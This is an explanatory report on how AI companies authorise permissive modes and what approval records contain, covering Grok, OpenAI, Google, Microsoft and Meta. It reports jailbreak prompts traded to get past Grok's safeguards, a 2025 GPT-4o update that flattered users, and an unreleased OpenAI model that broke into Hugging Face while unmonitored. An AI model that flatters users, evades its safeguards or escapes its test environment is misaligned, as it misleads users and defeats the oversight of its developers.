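# Internal approval records for deliberately permissive AI product features

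## What permissive modes are and what an approval record contains

A permissive mode is a setting, persona or product tier in which a company deliberately lets its AI produce content it refuses by default, for users or customers who choose the mode. Adult content is the best-known case, but a mode can also loosen the limits on insults, violence or dangerous information. An approval record is the set of documents that show who authorised the mode, when, on what evidence, over what objections and on what conditions. Where no single record exists, an investigator may be able to reconstruct the decision from its decision trail, made up of drafts, messages, minutes and reviews.

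Many of the public examples come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence in 2026. Karissa Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed an estimate that "not safe for work" (NSFW) uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Three US states sued over Grok's sexualised images between November 23 and December 1, 2026, and much of the argument is about how much of what happened was the company's choice.

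### Switches, personas and business settings

The simplest permissive mode is a setting the user turns on. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" option. Tom's Guide reported in *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* that paying subscribers who turned it on got sexualised content and partial nudity. The option appeared only after the user had turned on a separate NSFW setting, according to EPIC (2025), a US privacy group. Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode is also user-selected. xAI's FAQ described Unhinged answers as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

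A persona changes the character the user talks to, and the limits change with it. A month before Spicy, xAI had released Ani, an animated companion that flirts with users. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of Grok by a US children's safety nonprofit, lists romantic, "sexy", conspiracy and therapist modes alongside companions built for romantic or sexual roleplay. The Decoder found an adults-only personality in Grok's voice menu, among options such as Storyteller and Meditation. Personas make record-keeping harder because somebody writes each character's instructions, and a line of characterisation can add a new permission without anyone thinking of it as a safety change. Common Sense Media's testers also found that in long conversations, the companion offered to teenagers took on the voices and content of the adult companions.

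Business customers who build products on another company's model reach it through an API (a programming interface), where the supplier may run separate, adjustable filters on inputs and outputs. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes thresholds that developers can set for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, from "Block most" down to "Off". Google gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer might accept more content rated dangerous. Protections against core harms, such as material that endangers children, stay on regardless of the setting. The filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. This matters to anyone approving a setting, because "Block few" may let through content that is rated unlikely to be unsafe but could be very harmful.

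Under Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer may change the thresholds for violence, hate, sexual and self-harm content, but only customers whom Microsoft has approved may turn those filters partly or fully off. Only "managed" customers may apply for approval, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new managed customers. In May 2026, Andy Bell (2026), a customer whose startup processes sensitive data, reported on a Microsoft forum that Microsoft had refused one application and given the reason as "Unmanaged" (*Azure OpenAI API*). This record is thin, and the reason concerns the customer's status more than the risk of the use, but it does include an applicant, a decision and a stated reason.

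The supplier's approval record covers only one of several decisions. Someone at Microsoft decided earlier that customers should be able to remove the filters. Once the supplier approves, the customer decides whether to use the permission, and Google says "the onus is on developers" to apply its models responsibly. Microsoft's customers can also name a different filter configuration in a single request, overriding the deployment's configuration. A customer that wanted a complete record of its own permissive setting would have to log the filter choices made in individual requests.

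### Why a jailbreak or a loosened default is a different matter

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a user past limits the company meant to enforce. A loosened default changes what the product does for everyone, without users opting in. Either can produce the same image as a permissive mode, but the three differ in who made the choice.

According to an earlier edition of Google's documentation, its filters blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe by default. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the default is "Off", which Google justifies by the model's "inherent safety". The default filtering is looser, but the product as a whole may not be if the newer models refuse more by themselves. Developers who never open the settings get the new default when they move to a newer model.

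The dispute over Grok involves a permissive mode, a default and jailbreaks. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a complaint in which Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the company "marketed a 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity". For the default, Jones pointed to Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, in which the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and set few limits on sexual content. He also alleged that the company was slow to act when users openly traded jailbreak prompts. Jones argued that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", while the company said that "bad actors" found ways around the tool's protections and that it tightened them promptly.

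These two accounts call for different evidence: test results, incident logs and the dates of fixes if the trouble came from bad actors, and the approval record if it was a feature. State officials have shifted toward the second account within a year. When 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026, they did not accuse it of designing the platform for malicious purposes, according to Kelley Drye's summary, *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. By November, Jones was alleging deliberate choice. But the Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on press investigations, as Rankin noted, which suggests that their case about intent so far rests more on the company's public conduct and marketing than on its internal papers.

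It takes no investigation to establish that someone inside the company chose to offer a permissive mode, because the behaviour has a name, a place in a menu and sometimes a price. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, describes the Spicy and Unhinged modes as "designed to" give less reserved output.

It is harder to tell how far the choice went. Approving sexual images of invented adults does not mean approving undressed images of real ones, which the company maintains have no place in Grok. EPIC and its allies conceded in August 2025 that xAI did not offer Spicy for photographs that users uploaded, but added that the tool could still generate nude images resembling particular people. Perhaps whoever approved the mode knew this and accepted it as residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Perhaps nobody had tested for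 it. An outsider cannot tell which happened. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company without "a hard line at anything unpleasant" takes on a more complex problem "with more gray areas". Somebody has to decide what to allow in each gray area, and an approval record would contain that decision.

Somebody also chooses a loosened default, but the change can arrive in a routine update with no name or launch date, which makes it harder to trace to a decision. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt so that Grok ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The edit restricted Grok rather than loosening it, but it shows that one person could change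 the public product without approval. Users noticed the edit because xAI let them see its prompts.

### Four documents that people confuse

When asked for the approval record of a permissive mode, a company may provide any of four documents, only one of which records an approval.

A behaviour policy sets out what the model may and may not produce. Meta's internal chatbot standards, which leaked in 2025, are an example. A policy can contain hundreds of rules without anyone having decided to release a particular mode, in a particular form, to particular users. A system prompt is closer to the product because the model runs on it, but Grok's prompt shows only the instructions, not who accepted the consequences.

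A risk assessment analyzes what could go wrong. Common Sense Media's review of Grok is a clear example of an assessment with no deciding power, since xAI was free to ignore it. Between November 2025 and January 22, 2026, reviewers tested Grok on its app, its website and its X account, using free and paid plans and test accounts for ages 13 to 17. They found that the website did not check ages and the app took users at their word, which weakens the idea that only adults "choose" an adult mode. They rated Grok "Unacceptable" overall, and noted that they had attempted no sophisticated jailbreaks and may have missed some harmful outputs. An assessment by a company's own safety team also only informs the decision, unless the company's rules give that team a veto.

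The sign-off is the decision by which a named person or body with authority accepts the change and its remaining risk. It can be one line long, but it needs a name, a date, the product version, and some sign that the approver had read the assessment. "Looks good" in a chat channel might qualify if the writer had the authority and knew what they were approving, though an outsider usually cannot tell whether they did.

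The launch announcement, the last of the four, tells the public that the mode exists. It is the easiest to find and the weakest evidence of a decision. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* reproduced an August 3, 2025 post on X saying that an improved build of the Grok app was coming out every few days. Reporters disagreed about what Spicy permitted. TechRadar wrote that filters prevented actual nudity, while Tom's Guide described partial nudity. One of them may have been wrong, or they may have been describing different builds. If a product changes every few days, a launch sign-off covers the mode as it stood at launch, and a later reader has to know which version that was.

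### The questions a record has to answer

Six questions test what is in an approval record, and a seventh tests whether anyone will be able to read it.

1. What changed? The answer should name the behaviour that the company newly allows, the product version and the people who can reach it. "Adult content" is too vague, as the quarrel over real and invented people in Grok's images shows.

2. Who approved it? This means a person, or a body with known members and the authority to say yes. A department is not enough.

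3. When? The date matters most in relation to the warnings. New Mexico's lawsuit of December 1, 2026 includes the allegation that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI about Grok. The state's announcement does not give the dates of those warnings, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out. A warning that came before an approval bears on what the approver knew. One that came afterwards bears on why the company did not reverse course.

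4. On what evidence? Microsoft advises its customers to begin with restrictive settings and to relax them only after confirming acceptable behaviour. The record should contain that confirmation: the tests, the results, and who ran them.

5. Who objected, and what answer did they get? An objection with a reasoned reply is a sign of a working process. An approval file with no objections at all may mean that everyone agreed, or that nobody asked the people likely to disagree.

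6. What would make the company reverse the change? In January 2026, after a public outcry, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images with Grok. Jones has argued that this left the harm in place and "simply made that generation profitable". Had someone written down beforehand which events would lead to which restriction, an outsider could tell a planned safeguard from an improvised one.

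7. Where is the record, how long will the company keep it, and who outside can obtain it? Most records have a retention period, the time for which a company must keep them before it may destroy them. Outsiders may get access through a regulator's demand or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Both usually come long after the launch.

An invented case shows how a company can do much of this work and still be unable to answer the second question. Fernhill makes a storytelling app and plans an "After Dark" mode for adults. A policy manager writes nine pages of rules for it. A safety analyst writes a risk assessment warning that the app's age prediction (software that estimates from behaviour whether a user is a minor) misses one teenager in twelve, and recommending that Fernhill wait for a better version. The product lead brings both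 documents to a weekly meeting where nobody takes minutes. Afterwards he types "sounds like we're good for Thursday" into a chat channel that deletes its messages after 90 days. On Thursday an engineer closes a ticket headed "enable After Dark, all regions", and the marketing team posts a video.

A year later, a regulator asks who decided to launch with that error rate. The policy manager had written rules in case the mode shipped. The analyst had advised against it. The product lead believed the legal department had approved it in the meeting, but the lawyer remembers only a question about the name. The engineer followed the ticket. Fernhill can send the regulator the rules and the assessment that afternoon, which show what the mode allowed, what the company knew and who objected. But nobody can say who accepted the error rate of one in twelve. The closest thing to a sign-off was the chat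 message, which was deleted nine months ago.

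## What companies publish about who approves

Fernhill had no rule about who could accept the risk of a launch. Under OpenAI's published rule, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. But that rule applies only to dangers on the scale of a biological attack, and Meta's published procedure has a similar limit. An adult mode normally falls under ordinary product policy, and companies publish a good deal about what a model may do under that policy but very little about who decided it.

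### Who accepts the risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the review that the company's most powerful models must pass before release. It covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

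Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work and assess the residual risk. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

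The panel only advises. The chief executive or the designee can decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the panel cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This identifies who approved a release fairly well, although an investigator would also need to know whom the chief executive had designated that day. The reasons for the approval are less certain to be recorded. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the panel and the panel's "decision and reasoning", but doesn't commit to keeping an internal record of the chief executive's reasoning. If the chief executive overruled the panel, the file might contain a carefully argued recommendation against release and an unexplained decision to go ahead. OpenAI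 does commit to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, which narrows the gap. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, so more people than those who wrote the record should know about it. The framework sets no retention period for any of these documents.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Under the new document, the company writes a justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An approver who writes down those conditions has largely answered what would make the company reverse the change. The document also splits legal responsibility between OpenAI's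 American operating company and its Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees these risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment, and it sets no retention period either.

### Why an adult mode would probably miss these reviews

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably would not apply if the company added a text-only adult mode to a model it already sells. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI gives "significant new features" as an example, but only where they make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. An adult mode could easily count as one. However, the earlier reports are about weapons, hacking and self-improving AI, and allowing a model to write erotica does not make it better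 at any of those.

OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds, so loosening the public version's refusals would not change the Capabilities Report. It could change the Safeguards Report, because one defence OpenAI can claim against malicious users is that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks. If roleplay in an adult mode made it easier to extract weapons advice, that defence would be weaker, and the panel, which rules on unclear cases, might review the mode for that risk. But it would have no reason under the framework to ask how many teenagers get past the age check, or whether some adults come to depend on the character they talk to.

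OpenAI drew this boundary deliberately. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks a severe risk only if the risk is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's. Critics expect an adult mode to cause harms that would mostly build up one user at a time, and few would meet these criteria. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks because it did not fit the definition. OpenAI still studies its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being, but outside the framework.

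Neither framework identifies who accepts the residual risk of the lesser harms outside its scope. There is a sensible case for keeping that scope narrow. OpenAI argues that a high bar directs attention to the gravest risks, and a panel that also had to review flirtatious content would have less time to review risks from pathogens. It also says that its wider safety work deals with lesser harms.

The newer framework has a lower threshold, since it includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers "harmful manipulation", an area where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so one person's attachment to a companion chatbot would not easily fit. An adult mode could still enter a formal process after something went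 wrong, because OpenAI's incident response plan covers a broader range of safety problems, and reports can come from users, employees, regulators or the press. The resulting file would cover how the mode failed, but might not include why OpenAI launched it.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) is vaguer about who approves. Research or product teams review an assessment of the residual risk, with specialists from other fields "as needed". Then "a leadership team" approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. The section on governance does not identify the team's members or specify how long Meta keeps the assessment. The framework covers catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta acknowledges that it assesses much that the framework leaves out, so some other part of its "wider AI governance program" would cover an adult persona.

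### Permission in the Model Spec

An adult mode does appear in product policy. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, with some fixed limits and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content as part of a move away from "AI paternalism", and permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, reports that this version prohibited sexual content involving minors without exception and classed erotica and gore as "sensitive", which meant that the model could produce them in specific circumstances.

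When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would offer adult content, it told Fortune that the plan built on the latest Spec. The general permission had been in the Spec since February, about eight months before the announcement, so the mode may not have needed a new rule. Someone searching the Spec for the approval could easily mistake the February edit for the decision to launch.

It is hard to identify who approved even a single edit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI argues that this is necessary because nobody can hold the full set of behaviours and their consequences in their head, and it reports that colleagues often reach real agreement once they have written the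 tradeoffs down precisely. The process is good for catching mistakes but poor for establishing later who accepted a risk, because a broad set of stakeholders has no known membership.

The date on a version may also fall well after the decision and well before the change reaches users. OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation" of work that its staff have already done on behaviour, safety and policy, so the decision may be recorded in an earlier document. The writers aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models currently do.

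OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and features such as memory. Fernhill's equivalent of the Spec would be the policy manager's nine pages, where nobody would look for the one-in-twelve error rate in age prediction.

The Spec's text will probably survive, because OpenAI keeps the source in a public repository and plans to publish new versions there, although it no longer writes a blog post for every update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18 revision that clarified "appropriate relational interactions for teens". A larger revision on October 29 reorganised the guidance around five values and adjusted "some behavioral defaults", according to the copy of the notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A reader can compare the two versions to see which defaults changed,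 but the notes do not include approvers' names or any objections.

This is still useful. OpenAI argues that publishing the intended behaviour lets outsiders judge whether something a model does is "a bug or a feature", which is the point in dispute between Virginia and Grok's owner. If ChatGPT wrote erotica for an adult in a context that the Spec allowed, OpenAI would find it hard to call that an accident.

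The table sets the four documents side by side.

| Document | What triggers review | Who signs | What the company writes down | How long it keeps it | Would a text-only adult mode trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already addressed | The chief executive or a designee, on the panel's advice | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; the panel's decision and reasoning | No period given | Probably not, unless it weakened defences against weapons or hacking misuse |
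| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment of a covered model, or a material change in its risk | As in the Preparedness Framework; the Irish board has oversight for the EU | A model report and a justification for accepting the risk | No period given | Probably not |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Feedback, problems in testing, policy changes, new products | "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" | The public text | Versions go into a public repository | Only if the rules did not already allow the content |
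| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Development and release of a frontier model | "A leadership team" | A risk assessment with safeguards and residual risks | No period in the governance section | No, as far as the sexual content goes |

### The launch of an over-flattering model

OpenAI has published one unusually frank account of a launch decision that depended on how a model behaved toward users. On April 25, 2025, ten days after the date on the Preparedness Framework, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and in May it explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

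Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test models by talking to them said the behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company released the update because of the favourable test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

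The account covers the evidence and the objections better than most companies do in public, but it attributes the decision only to "we" and does not name an approver. OpenAI said that in future it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch, and would block a release over problems with personality or reliability even when it could not measure them well. That commitment is more relevant to an adult mode than anything in the two frameworks, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval.

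The same weighing would be harder for a permissive mode. The people who switch one on already want it, so a trial among them will nearly always favour launch. Objections are likely to come from a few specialists who have concerns but no numbers to support them. If nobody records those concerns, all the surviving evidence will favour launch.

### When the customer does the approving

A supplier can also leave the choice to the businesses that build on its model. Microsoft's process for switching filters off produces an application and an answer, but when a developer turns off one of Google's Gemini filters, the only record may be a line in the customer's own code.

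If the customer's engineers keep a history of code changes, they can probably find out who typed that line and when. But they still wouldn't know who accepted the risk, just as Fernhill's regulator could identify only the engineer who closed the ticket. The newer Gemini models have their filters off by default, so the customer's code may not contain such a line at all.

A supplier can ask for more, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a sensitive life sciences model released on October 30, 2026. According to the notes that Releasebot copied, both the organisation and its individual users need approval, and approval for a related product does not carry over. The model is off in business workspaces until the customer's administrator enables it. OpenAI and the customer therefore make separate decisions, and each should have an identifiable person behind it. OpenAI also requires organisations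 to apply and be verified before they can use its classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which only helps trained reviewers decide what to look at first.

An adult mode for business customers could work the same way. The supplier's file would then show whom it had trusted and for what purpose. Only the customer could keep a record of how it had tested the mode on its own users, which is the evidence a regulator would want after a complaint.

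### What SpaceX told investors

The most formal public statement about the risks of a permissive mode is in SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus. PC Gamer reported that the company warned that offering modes such as Spicy and Unhinged could lead to regulatory scrutiny, enforcement actions, lawsuits, damage to its reputation and a backlash from users or advertisers. SpaceX said this could also limit its ability to distribute its products in some countries or through some partners. It disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of minors, and that it faced proposed class actions over them.

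The filing is good evidence that by the time SpaceX submitted it, the company knew the modes themselves carried legal and commercial risk and was still offering them. It is much weaker evidence about the original approval. Spicy launched in August 2025, and lawyers drafted the warning months later, when the investigations were already under way, so it cannot establish what anyone knew on launch day.

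A risk disclosure doesn't have to identify an approver either. It is meant to tell investors what might go wrong, and they can price that risk without knowing who took it on. The paragraph may be more useful as a lead to internal records. Somebody had to tell the drafters that these two modes deserved a mention, and the drafts and messages behind the wording would form part of the decision trail if a court ordered SpaceX to hand them over.

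Elon Musk has come closer to putting his name to a rule. In March 2026, according to PC Gamer, he said that Grok Imagine may show anything that an R-rated film may show. The American R rating admits under-17s only with an adult. The statement has a date and an author with obvious authority, which is more than OpenAI provides for its Spec. But it includes no product version, test results or conditions for withdrawal. It also doesn't address the hardest case, which is generated images of real people who, unlike film actors, may not have agreed to appear or even know that the image exists.

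### Whether companies follow their own procedures

A published procedure shows what a company intended to do, but the company may not have followed it on a particular day. Two episodes give reason for caution.

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework, but it shows the weakness of any review that starts only when somebody expects trouble. An adult mode could escape scrutiny in the same way if a product team decided that it was a minor feature, and people seldom write down a decision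 not to ask for a review.

OpenAI was also changing its rules while applying them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, declared Astra the first OpenAI model to reach Critical and still linked to the 2025 framework. Anyone reconstructing a decision from those weeks would need to know which version of the rules the approver was using, as well as which version of the model.

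Accounts differ even on who was doing the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. The framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group to read the reports, but a later investigator would also want to find the people who wrote them.

The allegation against xAI is more direct. The company published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The Information reported, citing company documents, that the release violated the policy. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, had noticed the discrepancy first. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, said that xAI was violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". One breach involving a coding model is weak evidence of how xAI approved Spicy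 or Unhinged, but it is enough reason that a court or regulator should ask for the completed paperwork from a specific launch, not just a copy of the policy.

California has since passed a law that requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. The law helps only where a policy covers the decision. AI Lab Watch could catch xAI because xAI had published terms to check it against. Nobody can run the same check on an adult mode until a company publishes its terms for approving one.

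## Meta's chatbot rules, from a leak and from court documents

Meta keeps its detailed rules for chatbot behaviour private, and outsiders know them mainly through a leak. On August 14, 2025, Reuters described an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a report that also appeared as Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Five months later, a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico made public staff messages from early 2024 about romantic chatbots and about what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted. The leak and the lawsuit give an unusually full view of how an AI company loosened a chatbot's limits, but neither has produced a public document in which a named person accepts the risk.

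### What the leaked standards allowed

The document was more than 200 pages long. It covered the general assistant Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Staff and contractors who built and trained these products were supposed to use it to decide which responses to treat as acceptable.

A contractor who marked a response "acceptable" was only judging that it did not violate the standards, which did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. This is a reasonable way to write rules for people who need to know where the limit is. It also makes the document a list of what Meta was willing to tolerate, and someone had to decide on each item.

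Meta's standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, including flirting and romantic roleplay. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but they included sample answers to young children that Meta has since disowned.

This permission was a default, since the standards applied to Meta's ordinary assistant and users didn't have to turn anything on. The romantic companions in the New Mexico documents are closer to a permissive mode, because the user chooses or creates the character. Meta apparently used the same rules for both, so a single edit could have made both more permissive.

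Elsewhere in the document, Meta's staff drew fine distinctions in gray areas. Chatbots could not use hate speech, but an exception let them write statements demeaning people for their race or other protected characteristics. They could make false claims about a living person if they added that the claims were untrue. They could produce pictures of adults being punched, but not gore. Of three requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, a chatbot should refuse two outright, but could answer the third with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The document showed the fish picture next to the topless one the user presumably wanted, which was labelled unacceptable.

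Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the legal answer is unsettled, but that a platform that produces such material itself raises a different moral question from one that lets a user post it. The difference also matters a lot for record-keeping, because a social network can often say that nobody at the company chose a particular post, while a rule that permits a kind of answer was written by someone.

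### Approved text that the company called an error

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the policies prohibit content that sexualises children, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages Reuters had asked about, and declined to share the updated text.

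In a fuller statement, which Fox News also carried, Stone distinguished Meta's policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which teams had worked through hypothetical cases. If that distinction is accurate, the departments may have approved sound policies while someone else added the bad examples. But Stone did not tell The Verge who had added the notes or how long they had been there.

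Examples and policy are also not fully separate, because contractors learn the limits of a general rule from examples, as with the fish. The line about romantic conversation, as Reuters quoted it, reads like a general permission rather than an answer to one odd hypothetical. If contractors used that line to train the chatbots, the error could have reached the product whether or not Meta counted the line as policy.

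The recorded approval shows that the document went through the departments an outsider would hope to see on the list, but not that anyone in them had read the disputed passages. The approvers may have read and accepted them, in which case "error" is Meta's 2025 judgement of its own earlier decision. They may have approved 200 pages based on a summary. Or someone may have inserted the passages after the approval, leaving the approvers' names on text they had never seen.

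A version history would probably settle this quickly, because it would show who added each passage and when, and which version each department had approved. Meta has not released any such record.

Meta's explanation also creates a problem for the company. If the approvals are good evidence that Meta reviewed its chatbot rules carefully, they are equally good evidence that it approved the passages on children. If the reviewers somehow missed those passages, their approval is weak support for the rest of the document, including the parts Meta still defends.

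Even a careful approval would have covered only rules, like the nine pages that Fernhill's policy manager wrote for its adult mode. It would not show who decided to release romantic chatbots to teenagers.

### What the senators asked for

Within a month, US senators had sent Meta three letters asking for some of the missing history. Josh Hawley (2025), a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, sent the first on August 15. He said he intended to find out who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. He asked for every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, along with safety reviews, incident logs and anything prepared for senior leadership about the risks. He also told Meta to preserve relevant records, including text messages, task trackers and personal devices that employees used for work.

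Hawley requested a well-defined "decision trail" for the removal or revision of the standards, covering who decided, when, why, who was notified, and what changes Meta actually made across its products. Meta could answer that request in full by documenting one week in August 2025. In his numbered requests, Hawley did not directly ask for the names of the people who approved the original text. The drafts might show who they were, if the marked-up copies still include their editors' names.

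A second letter partly filled that gap. On August 19, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), including Hawley, asked what review Meta's original chatbot policies for under-18s had gone through and which individuals or teams "needed to sign off". They also asked how Meta's safety work related to its "time to market", citing press reports that the company's leaders had grown impatient with cautious product managers.

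Edward Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote on September 8 to ask how Meta had produced and approved the document and, separately, how it added examples and who approved them. Stone's explanation raises the second question. If examples went through the same approval as policies, Meta approved the passages on children. If they went through a weaker one, Meta was training chatbots on text that its own departments had not reviewed. Markey also asked whether the employees who attack Meta's models to find weaknesses had access to the standards. A tester with access might have seen a romantic answer to a minor, checked the standards, and concluded that there was nothing to report.

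Senator Josh Hawley sent Meta a longer list of demands on September 18, asking how it had weighed features that keep users engaged against the risks to children (Hawley, 2025). He also asked for the names of everyone involved in any decision to suppress, delay or drop research on the subject. Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap received similar demands that day, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Zuckerberg had turned down an invitation to testify.

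It is unclear what Meta produced in response. None of the senators appears to have published an answer, a draft of the standards or a list of approvers. Meta may have sent documents in confidence, which Hawley's second letter allowed for, or it may have sent very little. Markey had some reason for pessimism, because he says Meta replied to his 2023 letter about chatbots but ignored his question about whether it had studied their effects on young users.

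The revised rules became public through a leak, as the old ones had. Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using after the scandal, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

### The messages from early 2024

New Mexico could seek Meta's records through discovery in a lawsuit, a stronger tool than a letter. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its social networks, and the case was in discovery by 2025. Because Meta released its AI companions in early 2024, after the suit began, the state had to argue that records about them belonged in the case.

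The state alleged in two motions that Meta had refused to fully produce its chatbot records, and Meta's lawyers countered that the records were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, a digest of a Business Insider report. In October 2025 Meta told the court that producing them was "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. Torrez won the argument at a hearing on November 7, although it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to hand over, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

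Some of the results became public on January 26, 2026, in a filing that included employees' emails and messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The earliest dated objections are from January 2024, at about the time of the launch. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that offered adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block such characters, because they sexualised minors. Sinha and Davis were writing about adults who wanted underage characters, which is a more specific problem than coverage of the filing might suggest, and a different one from teenagers who talk to romantic chatbots.

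Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on that specific problem. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted relayed his view that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance. According to Reuters' paraphrase, the employee also said Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with "at least younger teens". That wording leaves unclear what a chatbot could say to a 16- or 17-year-old, and whether romance that stopped short of explicit sex was allowed for everyone.

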